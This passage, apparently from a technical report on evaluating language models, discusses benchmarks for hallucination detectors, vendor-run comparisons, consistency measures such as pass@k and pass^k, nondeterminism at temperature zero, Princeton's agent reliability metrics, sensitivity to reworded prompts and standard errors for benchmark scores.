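Choosing the cut-off with the best F1 means using the one that flags more readily, which lowers accuracy by 11 points. HHEM must have lost accuracy in a similar way, since flagging nothing would have given it an accuracy of about 55%, higher than its actual accuracy.

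Thresholds can't be the whole explanation, though. Microsoft's Azure Groundedness Detection, Google's Check Grounding and MiniCheck mark the unsupported passages themselves, so they needed no such search, and their accuracy fell in the same low range. They were also poor at locating the errors, with an F1 of 22% to 24% for the passages they marked. (Azure can't handle sources longer than 55,000 characters, so its result covers only 294 of the 483 answers.)

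### Cases chosen because detectors disagreed

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at Vectara, deliberately made *FaithBench* a hard test. They ran five detectors, including GPT-4o as a grader and the open version of HHEM, on summaries from Vectara's public leaderboard. They then kept the articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten models' summaries. They reasoned that people's time is wasted on errors that any detector can find.

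Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in the field, sorted the hallucinations into three groups. "Unwanted" hallucinations contradict the article or add something neither supported nor true. "Benign" ones add something that the article lacks but that a reader would accept from general knowledge. Reasonable people disagree about "questionable" ones. When the annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 0.75, on a scale similar to kappa, for telling unwanted hallucinations from consistent summaries, but it was only 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category.

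Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used a later version of FaithBench with 750 summaries of 75 articles. Their study, also largely a Vectara project, scored detectors on the 599 summaries that people had labelled either unwanted or consistent, and repeated the test on three older sets of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A detector that flags everything, nothing or a random selection gets 50%.

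| Detector | AggreFact | TofuEval | RAGTruth | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 69.4% | 64.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o with the Ragas prompt | 75.9% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 65.3% |
| o3-mini-high as a grader | 82.1% | 69.2% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

HHEM's balanced accuracy on FaithBench was near chance. Together with its F1 score, this implies that it caught only about 8% of the unwanted hallucinations and passed about 97% of the consistent summaries. When another model first split each summary into claims and HHEM checked them one at a time, its balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 66.7%, but its results on AggreFact and TofuEval fell.

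Part of the drop on FaithBench comes from how the cases were chosen. If two detectors disagree about a summary, one is right and the other is wrong, so on a set made up only of such summaries their accuracies must add up to 100%, however accurate both are elsewhere. A detector could be right on 95% of ordinary summaries and still score 50% on the disputed ones. Tamber and colleagues therefore warn that HHEM, which helped select the articles, may look worse on FaithBench than it otherwise would.

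But MiniCheck and o3-mini-high, which were not used to select the FaithBench cases, also scored lower on FaithBench than on the other sets, so the cases are hard for detectors in general. The 52.6% is a fair measure of how HHEM performs on disputed summaries, but it is a poor guide to how often HHEM would be right about a shop's everyday summaries.

Tamber and colleagues also tested a remedy called FaithJudge. Before the grader marks a summary, FaithJudge gives it the other nine models' summaries of the same article and the hallucinations that people found in them. This raised o3-mini-high's score from 68.8% to 84.0%. With FaithJudge, the grader caught 322 of the 396 unwanted hallucinations (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent summaries (87%). A majority vote among several graders did no better.

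The labelled examples show the grader where models tend to go wrong with that article, and it caught more hallucinations when given more examples. FaithJudge therefore suits a leaderboard on which every model summarises the same articles. It is less suited to checking a customer-service assistant, which constantly gets new questions that don't come with nine other labelled answers.

### Natural and planted errors

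Planted errors are popular with testers because they know which answers are meant to be wrong and don't have to search long documents for mistakes. Generating wrong answers systematically allowed Pandit, Xu and colleagues to build a test of 10,000 medical question-and-answer pairs in *MedHallu*.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared hallucinations that models produce unprompted with errors that a model was asked to write. The researchers work at Amazon, which sells Bedrock Guardrails, but they tested general methods and no commercial product. They built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that three models gave to questions about supplied documents. About 35% of the answers contain an unprompted hallucination. For contrast, they used HaluEval, whose makers had asked GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers.

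The comparison included a small language model trained on labelled answers from each set and an untrained grader, Claude Sonnet 3.5.

| F1 for catching hallucinations | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Untrained grader | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |

The trained detector was almost perfect on planted errors, but on TRIVIA+ it did slightly worse than a grader with no training. The likely reason is that answers written to be wrong differ in style from answers written to be right, so a detector can learn the style without learning to check the source. Chen and colleagues support this with a plot of the answers' embeddings, in which the planted hallucinations are separate from the correct answers while the natural ones are mixed in with them. HaluEval also has a higher share of bad answers than the other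 two sets, and F1 tends to fall as that share falls, but this explains very little of the trained detector's drop.

Natural errors can be very small. Tamber and colleagues describe a news article in which a chemical is "reportedly carcinogenic", while in Grok 3's summary it is simply carcinogenic. In the same article, the authorities planned a factory for one city and moved the project after protests, but in the summary the factory itself moved.

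Arize's *A New Standard for Evaluating Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, however, describes a set of 72,155 samples in seven languages and reports that models found synthetic hallucinations far harder to detect than natural ones. Arize sells Phoenix, one of the two tools that did well in the AIMultiple test. The two findings are compatible if the difficulty depends on how someone plants the error. Swapping Delhi for Mumbai produces an easy case, while a careful writer can produce a wrong answer subtler than most natural ones. A buyer should therefore look at a few of the test's wrong answers before relying on its score.

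Graders also do worse on longer sources. On TRIVIA+, the untrained grader's F1 was 72% for sources of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 62% for longer ones, while the trained detector's fell from 70% to 50%. The PlaceboBench documents are far longer. Azure had to skip 39% of the answers because their source text exceeded 55,000 characters. Long documents and natural errors together explain much of why Ragas got 62% on PlaceboBench while similar graders got 90% on AIMultiple's questions.

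Scores can also differ because the labels are sometimes wrong. Individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so each answer got up to six labels. Some testers save money by having a language model write the labels. Chen and colleagues tried this with a grader that had nearly the same prompt as the model that wrote the labels. The grader's F1 was 92.9% against those labels but 69.2% against the human labels, because the two models made the same mistakes and those mistakes counted as correct.

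Results for model graders also go out of date. Vectara repeated a published test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same prompt template and found that precision and recall had almost swapped values. Vectara attributes this to OpenAI updating the models between the two tests. Vectara has an interest in this finding because it sells a classifier as an alternative to model graders, but anyone who depends on a hosted model faces the same problem.

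### How often a flag is right

The tests described so far contain far more bad answers than a decent assistant should produce. Bad answers make up half of the AIMultiple test, about 45% of PlaceboBench and two-thirds of the FaithBench summaries that Tamber and colleagues scored. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually bad, falls as bad answers become rarer, so a tool's flags will be less trustworthy in use than in any of these tests. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity is 80% accurate however many answers are bad, but 80% of its flags are right when half of the answers are bad and only 17% when one in twenty is.

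This problem affects better tools too. In the AIMultiple test, 43 of Weave's 45 flags were right, or 96%. If only one answer in twenty were bad, about 53% of its flags would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. Opik raised no false alarms, but the test included only 50 clean answers. A tool that wrongly flags 6% of clean answers would flag none of 50 about once in 22 tries. If that were Opik's true rate, only about 28% of its flags would be right with one bad answer in twenty.

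Braintrust, which sells an evaluation platform, advises engineers to test each tool on their own prompts and documents before choosing one. This may take more labelling than they expect. If one answer in twenty is bad, a random sample of 200 contains about ten bad answers, too few to tell a sensitivity of 70% from one of 90%. To estimate sensitivity, a company can add known bad answers, such as those its customers have complained about, but it should estimate the base rate from the random sample alone.

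### Sellers that test their own products

In three comparisons that come from or have ties to a seller, that seller's product finished at or near the top.

| Seller | Result for its own tool | Best competing result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4% accuracy | 62.3% (Amazon Bedrock Guardrails) |
| Guardrails AI | 0.766 | 0.752 (MiniCheck) |
| Cleanlab | among the top two on all six datasets | a plain model grader or Prometheus, depending on the dataset |

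Blue Guardrails describes its product as an agent that uses a language model to verify answers, and gives no further reason for its 32-point lead. AI-Radar reports that the PlaceboBench dataset is available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so outsiders can check the labels and run their own tools. Such checks are worthwhile because the tool agrees with the labels far more closely than individual annotators did on TRIVIA+, where the documents were much shorter. The labels may be unusually clear-cut, or the tool may be very good. The company may also have built the tool and written the labelling rules around the same definition of hallucination, in which case competitors would lose points for using a slightly different one. An independent test on other documents could distinguish between these explanations.

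Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks the company's ProvenanceLLM first, ahead of MiniCheck, Microsoft (0.648), Vectara (0.632) and Google (0.496). The company has released the dataset, which includes 693 samples covering seven types of error, such as a wrong name or a wrong circumstance. It attributes its lead mainly to detecting names and other entities that contradict the source. ProvenanceLLM beat MiniCheck by only 1.5 points and took about six times as long per answer. Guardrails AI recommends MiniCheck for chatbots that have to respond quickly.

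Sardana's study is the comparison that favours Cleanlab's TLM. The paper lists Sardana's affiliation as San Jose State University, and the code is in Cleanlab's public repository. TLM or a plain model grader did best on questions about financial reports. Sardana suggests that specially trained detectors may not handle such complicated questions, and that they may become less reliable over time because they were trained on the mistakes of older models.

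Two choices in the study probably helped TLM. The study counted any incorrect answer as a hallucination, so HHEM and Lynx lost points when they passed an answer that was faithful to an outdated page. It also used only four datasets from the HaluBench collection and dropped the rest because they contained many labelling errors. That is a sound reason, but readers have to trust that the author checked the other four just as carefully. On the other hand, the study left out Lynx's results on the datasets Lynx had trained on, which kept that competitor from having an unfair advantage.

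Some sellers rank products without measuring their accuracy. Future AGI ranks its own product first among five detection tools, saying it covers every stage from testing during development to blocking bad answers in use. That coverage may be useful to a buyer, but it isn't evidence that the tool flags answers correctly.

Unlike the other sellers, Vectara has published a poor result for its own tool. Its researchers reported that HHEM scored close to chance on FaithBench, and a company has little reason to invent a result like that. Their second paper presents a better method, FaithJudge, but that method is also Vectara's.

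Independent researchers have mostly tested methods and rarely commercial products. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), an academic at KTH in Stockholm, asked 29 models about his own biography, marked the false claims himself and then checked whether model graders could find them. The best graders reached an F1 of 0.93. He could be surer of his labels than almost any other annotator, but the test covers one short and simple subject, so it is closer to AIMultiple's questions than to PlaceboBench.

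### Model rankings that depend on the detector

Any weakness in HHEM can also affect Vectara's public ranking of language models. Tamber and colleagues checked two rankings of the ten models in FaithBench against the human labels. Of the 45 pairs of models, Vectara's leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order and FaithJudge put six. A random order would get about 22 wrong.

The leaderboard agreed more closely with the human ranking in the first version of FaithBench than in the later one. Bao and colleagues found that the two rankings mostly agreed in that first version, with only six pairs out of order by their figures. The later version has more articles and combines the annotators' labels by a different rule, so the human ranking isn't fixed. It also depends on which hallucinations count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but joint seventh when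 benign and questionable ones counted too, because it often added true background information. Galileo's Hallucination Index, which used GPT-4o as its grader, had ranked it the best proprietary model.

In late 2025 Vectara rebuilt its leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and the commercial version of HHEM as the only grader. Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. Vectara plausibly attributes the increase to longer and harder articles, but detectors also make more mistakes on long sources, and the announcement includes no comparison of HHEM's verdicts on the new articles with human labels. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether HHEM misses more hallucinations from some models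 than from others, which could make the ranking wrong.

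## Measuring consistency across repeated and reworded questions

Most benchmarks ask a model each question once. The model may answer differently if the tester asks again or a customer words the question differently. To measure consistency, a tester repeats or rewords each question and compares the answers.

### How much the answers agree

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times which gas makes up most of Mars's atmosphere, without giving it answer options. The model answers "carbon dioxide" five times, "CO2" twice, "nitrogen" twice and "argon" once. The tester must decide whether to count "CO2" and "carbon dioxide" as the same answer, and this decision affects every measure of agreement.

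| Measure | Answers grouped by wording | Answers grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 50% | 70% |
| Pairwise agreement | 27% | 49% |
| Entropy | 1.76 bits | 1.16 bits |

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of runs that give the same answer. Ten runs make 45 pairs. When answers are grouped by meaning, the seven carbon dioxide answers make 21 matching pairs and the two nitrogen answers make one, so pairwise agreement is 22/45, or about 49%. This measure also depends on how the less common answers are distributed. If the model had answered "nitrogen" three times and never "argon", the most common answer would still have a share of 70%, but pairwise agreement would be 53%.

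Entropy measures how widely the answers scatter. If p is the share of runs in each group, then

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

The entropy of a model's answers across repeated runs is 0 if all the runs agree, and it rises as the answers split into more groups of more equal size. When the groups are based on meaning, researchers call it semantic entropy. This is useful for free text, where two replies rarely match word for word. Usually a second language model decides which replies mean the same thing, so its mistakes affect the result.

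### At least one success, or all of them

If a task has a clear pass or fail, testers can compare whether each run passed instead of comparing the answers. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports two such measures. Pass@k, which comes from research on code generation, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs. Pass^k is the share that it solves in all k runs. This measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service conversations.

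If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each run, and the runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

As *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out, the second formula can fail when runs influence each other or share a cause, such as a slow server.

Two agents can both have an accuracy of 60% but differ in consistency. One solves the same six tasks in every ten on every run and fails the other four, while the other has a 60% chance of solving any task on any run.

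| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one run | 60% | 60% |
| pass@2 | 60% | 84% |
| pass^2 | 60% | 36% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |

Which agent is better depends on whether failed runs can be discarded. A programmer with good automatic tests can let the erratic agent try eight times and keep a version that passes. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds has to accept the result of every run, so it needs an agent with a high pass^k.

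The table also shows that raising an agent's average accuracy to the power k is an unreliable way to estimate pass^k. It works for the erratic agent but gives the same 1.7% for the steady one. Real agents fall between the two. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run but only 25% in all of eight runs, though it mislabels the second figure "pass@8". If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of solving each task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks dependably.

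*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times. After each run, a program checked the records and failed the run if any change was wrong, missing or extra. Claude Opus 5 had the highest accuracy, 66.5%, but solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 runs. On the other tasks, it succeeded in a little over a third of its runs.

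The much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B had an accuracy of 51.7%. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. It solved the remaining 78% in some runs and failed them in others, with an average success rate of 52% on those tasks. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can also differ between runs.

A model can be more consistent on some kinds of task than on others. In *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on tasks labelled "go" than on those labelled "stop", while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on the "stop" tasks.

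*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by the accuracy on one run to separate consistency from accuracy. The steady agent gets 1 and the erratic one gets 0.36. The separation is incomplete, because the ratio still rises with accuracy even when an agent is not certain to solve any task. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task would get 0.81.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Most commercial services can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the replies should therefore be identical.

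Part of the reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that keeps three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model does a huge number of additions for every token.

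Rounding makes a model's replies vary only if the order of the additions changes. In September 2025 Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained why the order changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises their argument that a server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the customer can't control how many other people are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that this varying load is the main reason nearly all such services give varying replies, whatever type of chip they run on.

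A difference in the last digit usually has no effect, because one token is clearly ahead. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one comes first. The model then writes a different word, and the rest of the text can diverge from there (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). According to course slides from UNC Charlotte, the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The researchers then rewrote the operations so that the batch size no longer affected the sums, and all 1,000 replies were identical. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the serving software SGLang now offers a mode based on this work.

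More than the phrasing can vary between runs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) cites studies in which the extracted answers and generated code also varied at temperature zero. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) adds that a reasoning model's accuracy can change with the number format and with the type and number of chips.

Performing the additions in a fixed order makes a reply repeatable, but it doesn't increase the probability the model assigns to that reply. If two answers are nearly tied, the software will pick the same one every time it runs the same prompt, but a slightly different prompt could still produce the other.

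### Changes from day to day

Results can also drift over weeks or months, sometimes because the developer has changed the model. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites an early case in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers dropped from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. It also describes a suspected decline in GPT-5.6 Sol within days in July 2026, shortly before OpenAI reported changes to the model.

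They then ran about 100 short tests on each of 16 models in the second half of August 2026, testing most of the models daily. The rankings at the top kept changing. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on 23 and 26 August. However, the two models averaged 73% and 72%, and no model was run more than once a day. The score of a model with a 73% chance of passing each test would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 4 points, even if nobody changed the model. The changes in ranking are therefore weak evidence of drift. Several runs on the same day would show how much of the variation is noise.

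For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They used temperature 1 and collected 6,930 answers. The average score was 63%, and they found daily and weekly cycles but no long-term trend. They say the cycles account for 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages and move the score by up to 14 points. They suggest providers may use methods that need less computation when their servers are busy, although they didn't measure this.

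The published figures give some reason to doubt the cycles. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 26 points, so even without cycles, averages of ten independent answers would have a standard deviation of about 8.2 points. The strengths listed for the six cycles imply a figure of about 8.3 for the actual averages, which leaves very little for cycles to explain. There was also no peak at 24 hours. The proposed explanation is a daily rhythm that changes over the week, but that should produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours, and the study found them at 21 and 31. The study also tested only one model on one problem. It is a good reason to spread test runs over several days, but it doesn't establish that models get worse at busy times.

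### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University combined repeated runs with several other checks. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 with known errors.

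Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. The researchers also tested the agents with five rewordings of each task, with simulated failures in 20% of tool calls, and with changes to data formats, such as a different date format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

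| Dimension | Metric | What the researchers calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Action types | how similar the mix of actions is between runs |
| | Action order | how similar the sequence of actions is between runs |
| | Resources | how little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy |
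| | Environment | accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − calibration error |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of the stated confidence |
| | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity, over tasks with a broken rule |

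All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The robustness ratios are capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under worse conditions. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with only the Brier metric used for predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The researchers' main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied a lot, particularly on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in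 more ways, which makes their runs more varied.

Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed formats. They differed more in how they handled reworded instructions, and several did markedly worse on reworded GAIA tasks. Calibration had improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the ability of models to tell their successes from their failures, had improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was of little use, because keeping only the tasks on which they were most confident worked about as well as keeping tasks at random. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

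Part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from the scale. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 17% to 80% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and had little room to rise, because every agent scored between 0.84 and 0.99 on it. The results for outcome consistency and discrimination are better evidence that progress has been slow.

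Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they used a single scaffold for each. A language model judged safety, so the safety results share the weaknesses of such judges. Running at temperature zero may also overstate reliability, because an agent sometimes needs a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy. They also defend measuring consistency separately from accuracy. A perfectly accurate agent is automatically consistent, they say, but below 100% accuracy, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as the steady and erratic ones above.

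### The score of a coin-flipping agent

The outcome metric, (2p − 1)², should be 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. But nobody can observe two and a half successes in five runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time will get these scores:

| Successes in five runs | Probability | Score for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1 |
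| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

The least consistent agent possible still scores an average of (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) ÷ 32 = 0.2 out of 1.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree with any agent that isn't perfectly consistent. If the true chance of success is p and the tester does K runs, the observed share of successes has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. The average score is therefore

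average score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

Let S be the true score, (2p − 1)². Since 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − S, this becomes

average score = S + (1 − S)/K

and solving for S gives

S = (K × average score − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

With five runs, the lowest outcome score on Princeton's list falls from 0.55 to about 0.44 and the highest from 0.87 to about 0.84. The agents stay in the same order, but the gaps between their scores grow by a quarter.

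The paper doesn't make this correction. According to the tracker, the score should describe the five runs that took place, not estimate how the agent would behave in general. That is a legitimate choice, but most readers want to know how the agent behaves in general. Without the correction, scores based on different numbers of runs also aren't comparable. A coin-flipping agent gets 0.2 with five runs and 0.05 with 20.

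The current formula replaced an earlier one that had a worse problem. Princeton University's *Methodology* describes the earlier formula, which divided one estimate of the variance by another. Whenever a task's five runs didn't all agree, the ratio was 1.25, so the score was about −0.25 and the software raised it to 0. A task with four successes in five therefore scored the same as one with three. Four readers reported the mistake, and the final paper corrects it.

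Neither version removes the influence of accuracy. The least accurate agent on the list, at 17%, has an outcome score of 0.80 because it fails consistently. The agent with the lowest outcome score is right 50% of the time. An agent with an average accuracy of 80% can't have a true score below 0.36, however erratic it is, while one with 50% can drop to 0. Outcome scores are therefore most informative for comparing agents of similar accuracy.

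### Rewording the question

Early studies of rewording reported alarmingly large differences in accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a difference of 76 percentage points, found with FormatSpread, a method that varies details such as spacing and separators. That was the most extreme case, and the models were much weaker than today's.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) found in *ReliableEval* that the choice of prompt could still decide which model ranked first. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks, using many equivalent prompts. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone could pick a prompt to get the ranking they wanted.

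They propose testing each model on a random sample of prompts and reporting the spread of its scores. To decide how many prompts to use, the tester first runs a cheap model on 100 of them. The software then draws smaller samples from these results to find the smallest size at which the average and the variance are within 0.01 of the full results at least 90% of the time. The number of prompts needed depends on both the benchmark and the model.

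Faghih and colleagues looked at individual questions as well as averages. They had GPT-4.1 mini reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, and discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. They tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, at temperature zero. Average accuracy typically changed by only 0 to 5 points, because gains on some questions mostly offset losses on others. But for up to 23% of questions, the mark for the original wording differed from the most common mark across all the wordings, and for up to 47%, answers were marked correct for some wordings and incorrect for others.

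On the factual questions, these percentages include switches from a wrong answer to "I don't know", because a reply could be marked correct, incorrect or declined. For example, GPT-3.5's mark changed on 21.8% of the questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It got 9.1% right with the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote across the wordings, so at most 15.9 of the 21.8 points involved a right answer.

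Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that the two meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of them. If one rewording in 20 changes the meaning and each question has five rewordings, nearly a quarter of the questions will have at least one that changes the meaning.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all 13 models scored 3 to 6 points lower on average across the wordings than on the original. If rewording only added noise, some models should have improved. Either the rewordings made the problems harder or less clear, or the models had an advantage on the original text.

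Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in every wording. These correspond to pass@k and pass^k, with rewordings in place of repeats. When a model was right in only some wordings, having it reword the question and answer several versions recovered some of the lost accuracy.

### Is it the model or the marking?

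*Flaw or Artifact* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt changes comes from rigid marking. If a prompt labels the options with numbers instead of letters, or invites a longer reply, a scoring program that expects one format may mark a correct answer as wrong. The model then seems to have changed its answer when only the format has changed.

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates and two scoring methods. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the small model Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90%, depending on the template, when the evaluation software compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points. It fell to about half a point when a language model graded written replies instead. The ranking of the four open models also became much more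 stable, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

A comparison on the MATH benchmark supports their explanation. On that benchmark, the harness used an algebra program to recognise equivalent answers, and the scores were about as stable as with a model grader. Careful marking seems to matter more than whether a language model does the marking.

However, the study's human check shows that the marking doesn't account for all of the inconsistency. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, the share was 48%. The rankings on that benchmark also remained unsteady, with a correlation of only 0.50 for the four open models when a model graded the answers. The study's figure of 0.90 includes three stronger commercial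 models, which are easy to rank above the smaller ones.

The two sides agree more than the paper's title suggests. Hua and colleagues show that a model's average score is fairly stable when the marking is good, and Faghih and colleagues also found that the average changes little. Both found that many individual answers change. The stable averages offer some reassurance to a developer choosing between models, but less to a customer who asks a question once and might have received a different answer with another wording.

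Neither study shows how many of those changes the rewording caused. Both used settings that should make replies repeatable, but answers can vary at temperature zero even when the prompt is unchanged. A tester can separate the effect of rewording from this variation by asking the original question as many times as there are rewordings, then comparing how often the answer changes in each set.

The results from Rabanser and colleagues are more recent but don't settle the dispute. The agents they tested kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy when the instructions were reworded. The rewordings imitated real users, with typos and abbreviations, so they changed more than the phrasing. The large drops were on GAIA, where an answer must match the answer key apart from some differences in format, so rigid marking could explain part of them. On τ-bench, where a program checks the final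 state of the database, most leading models lost little accuracy.

### Consistent but wrong

The model that always answers "nitrogen" to the Mars question has perfect consistency by every measure above. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) cites studies from medicine and education in which consistency and correctness were only weakly related.

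Inconsistency is more informative about accuracy than consistency is. If a question has only one right answer, a model can't be right more often than it gives its most common answer. An assistant that gives five different refund times in five runs, for example, is wrong in at least four of them.

Broadwater ran prompts from a safety benchmark 100 times each and found failures, such as harmful replies, in 5.5% of runs at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1. An overall failure rate can't establish whether replies to the same prompt vary, although Broadwater takes the 5.5% as a sign that they do even at temperature zero. A model that always failed on 5.5% of the prompts would produce the same figure as one with a 5.5% chance of failing on every prompt. The developer could find and fix the first model's problem after running each prompt once, but would need many runs to detect the second's.

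For some uses, variety is an advantage. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it always produced the same ideas. They also note that an agent that tries different routes may find a better one or get around an unexpected obstacle, so testers can leave the action metrics out of the overall score. Pass@k depends on variety too, since eight identical attempts are no better than one. How much inconsistency is acceptable also depends on whether someone checks the output before it takes effect. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, but an unattended agent can refund the wrong amount before anyone notices.

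## How much uncertainty a reported score carries

Suppose a model gets 152 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond right, or about 77%. If the benchmark had contained a different 198 questions of the same kind, the model would probably have scored a little higher or lower, even if it always gave the same answer to the same question. A tester can estimate the likely size of that difference from the score.

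### The standard error of a percentage

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The tester wants to know p, the model's accuracy on the whole pool. Each mark is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its variance, the average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

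Adding up n independent marks multiplies the variance by n. Dividing the total by n to get a percentage then divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

For a score of 77% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198) = 0.030, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, on either side of the score, from 71% to 83%. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true accuracy.

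The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many questions. The standard error also depends on the score. On 198 questions, it is 3.6 percentage points at a score of 50% and 2.1 points at 90%.

### More runs or more questions

A model's marks vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder for it than others, and it may answer the same question differently on another run. If xᵢ is the model's chance of getting question i right, the variance of a single mark splits into

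p(1 − p) = variance of xᵢ between questions + average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) within questions

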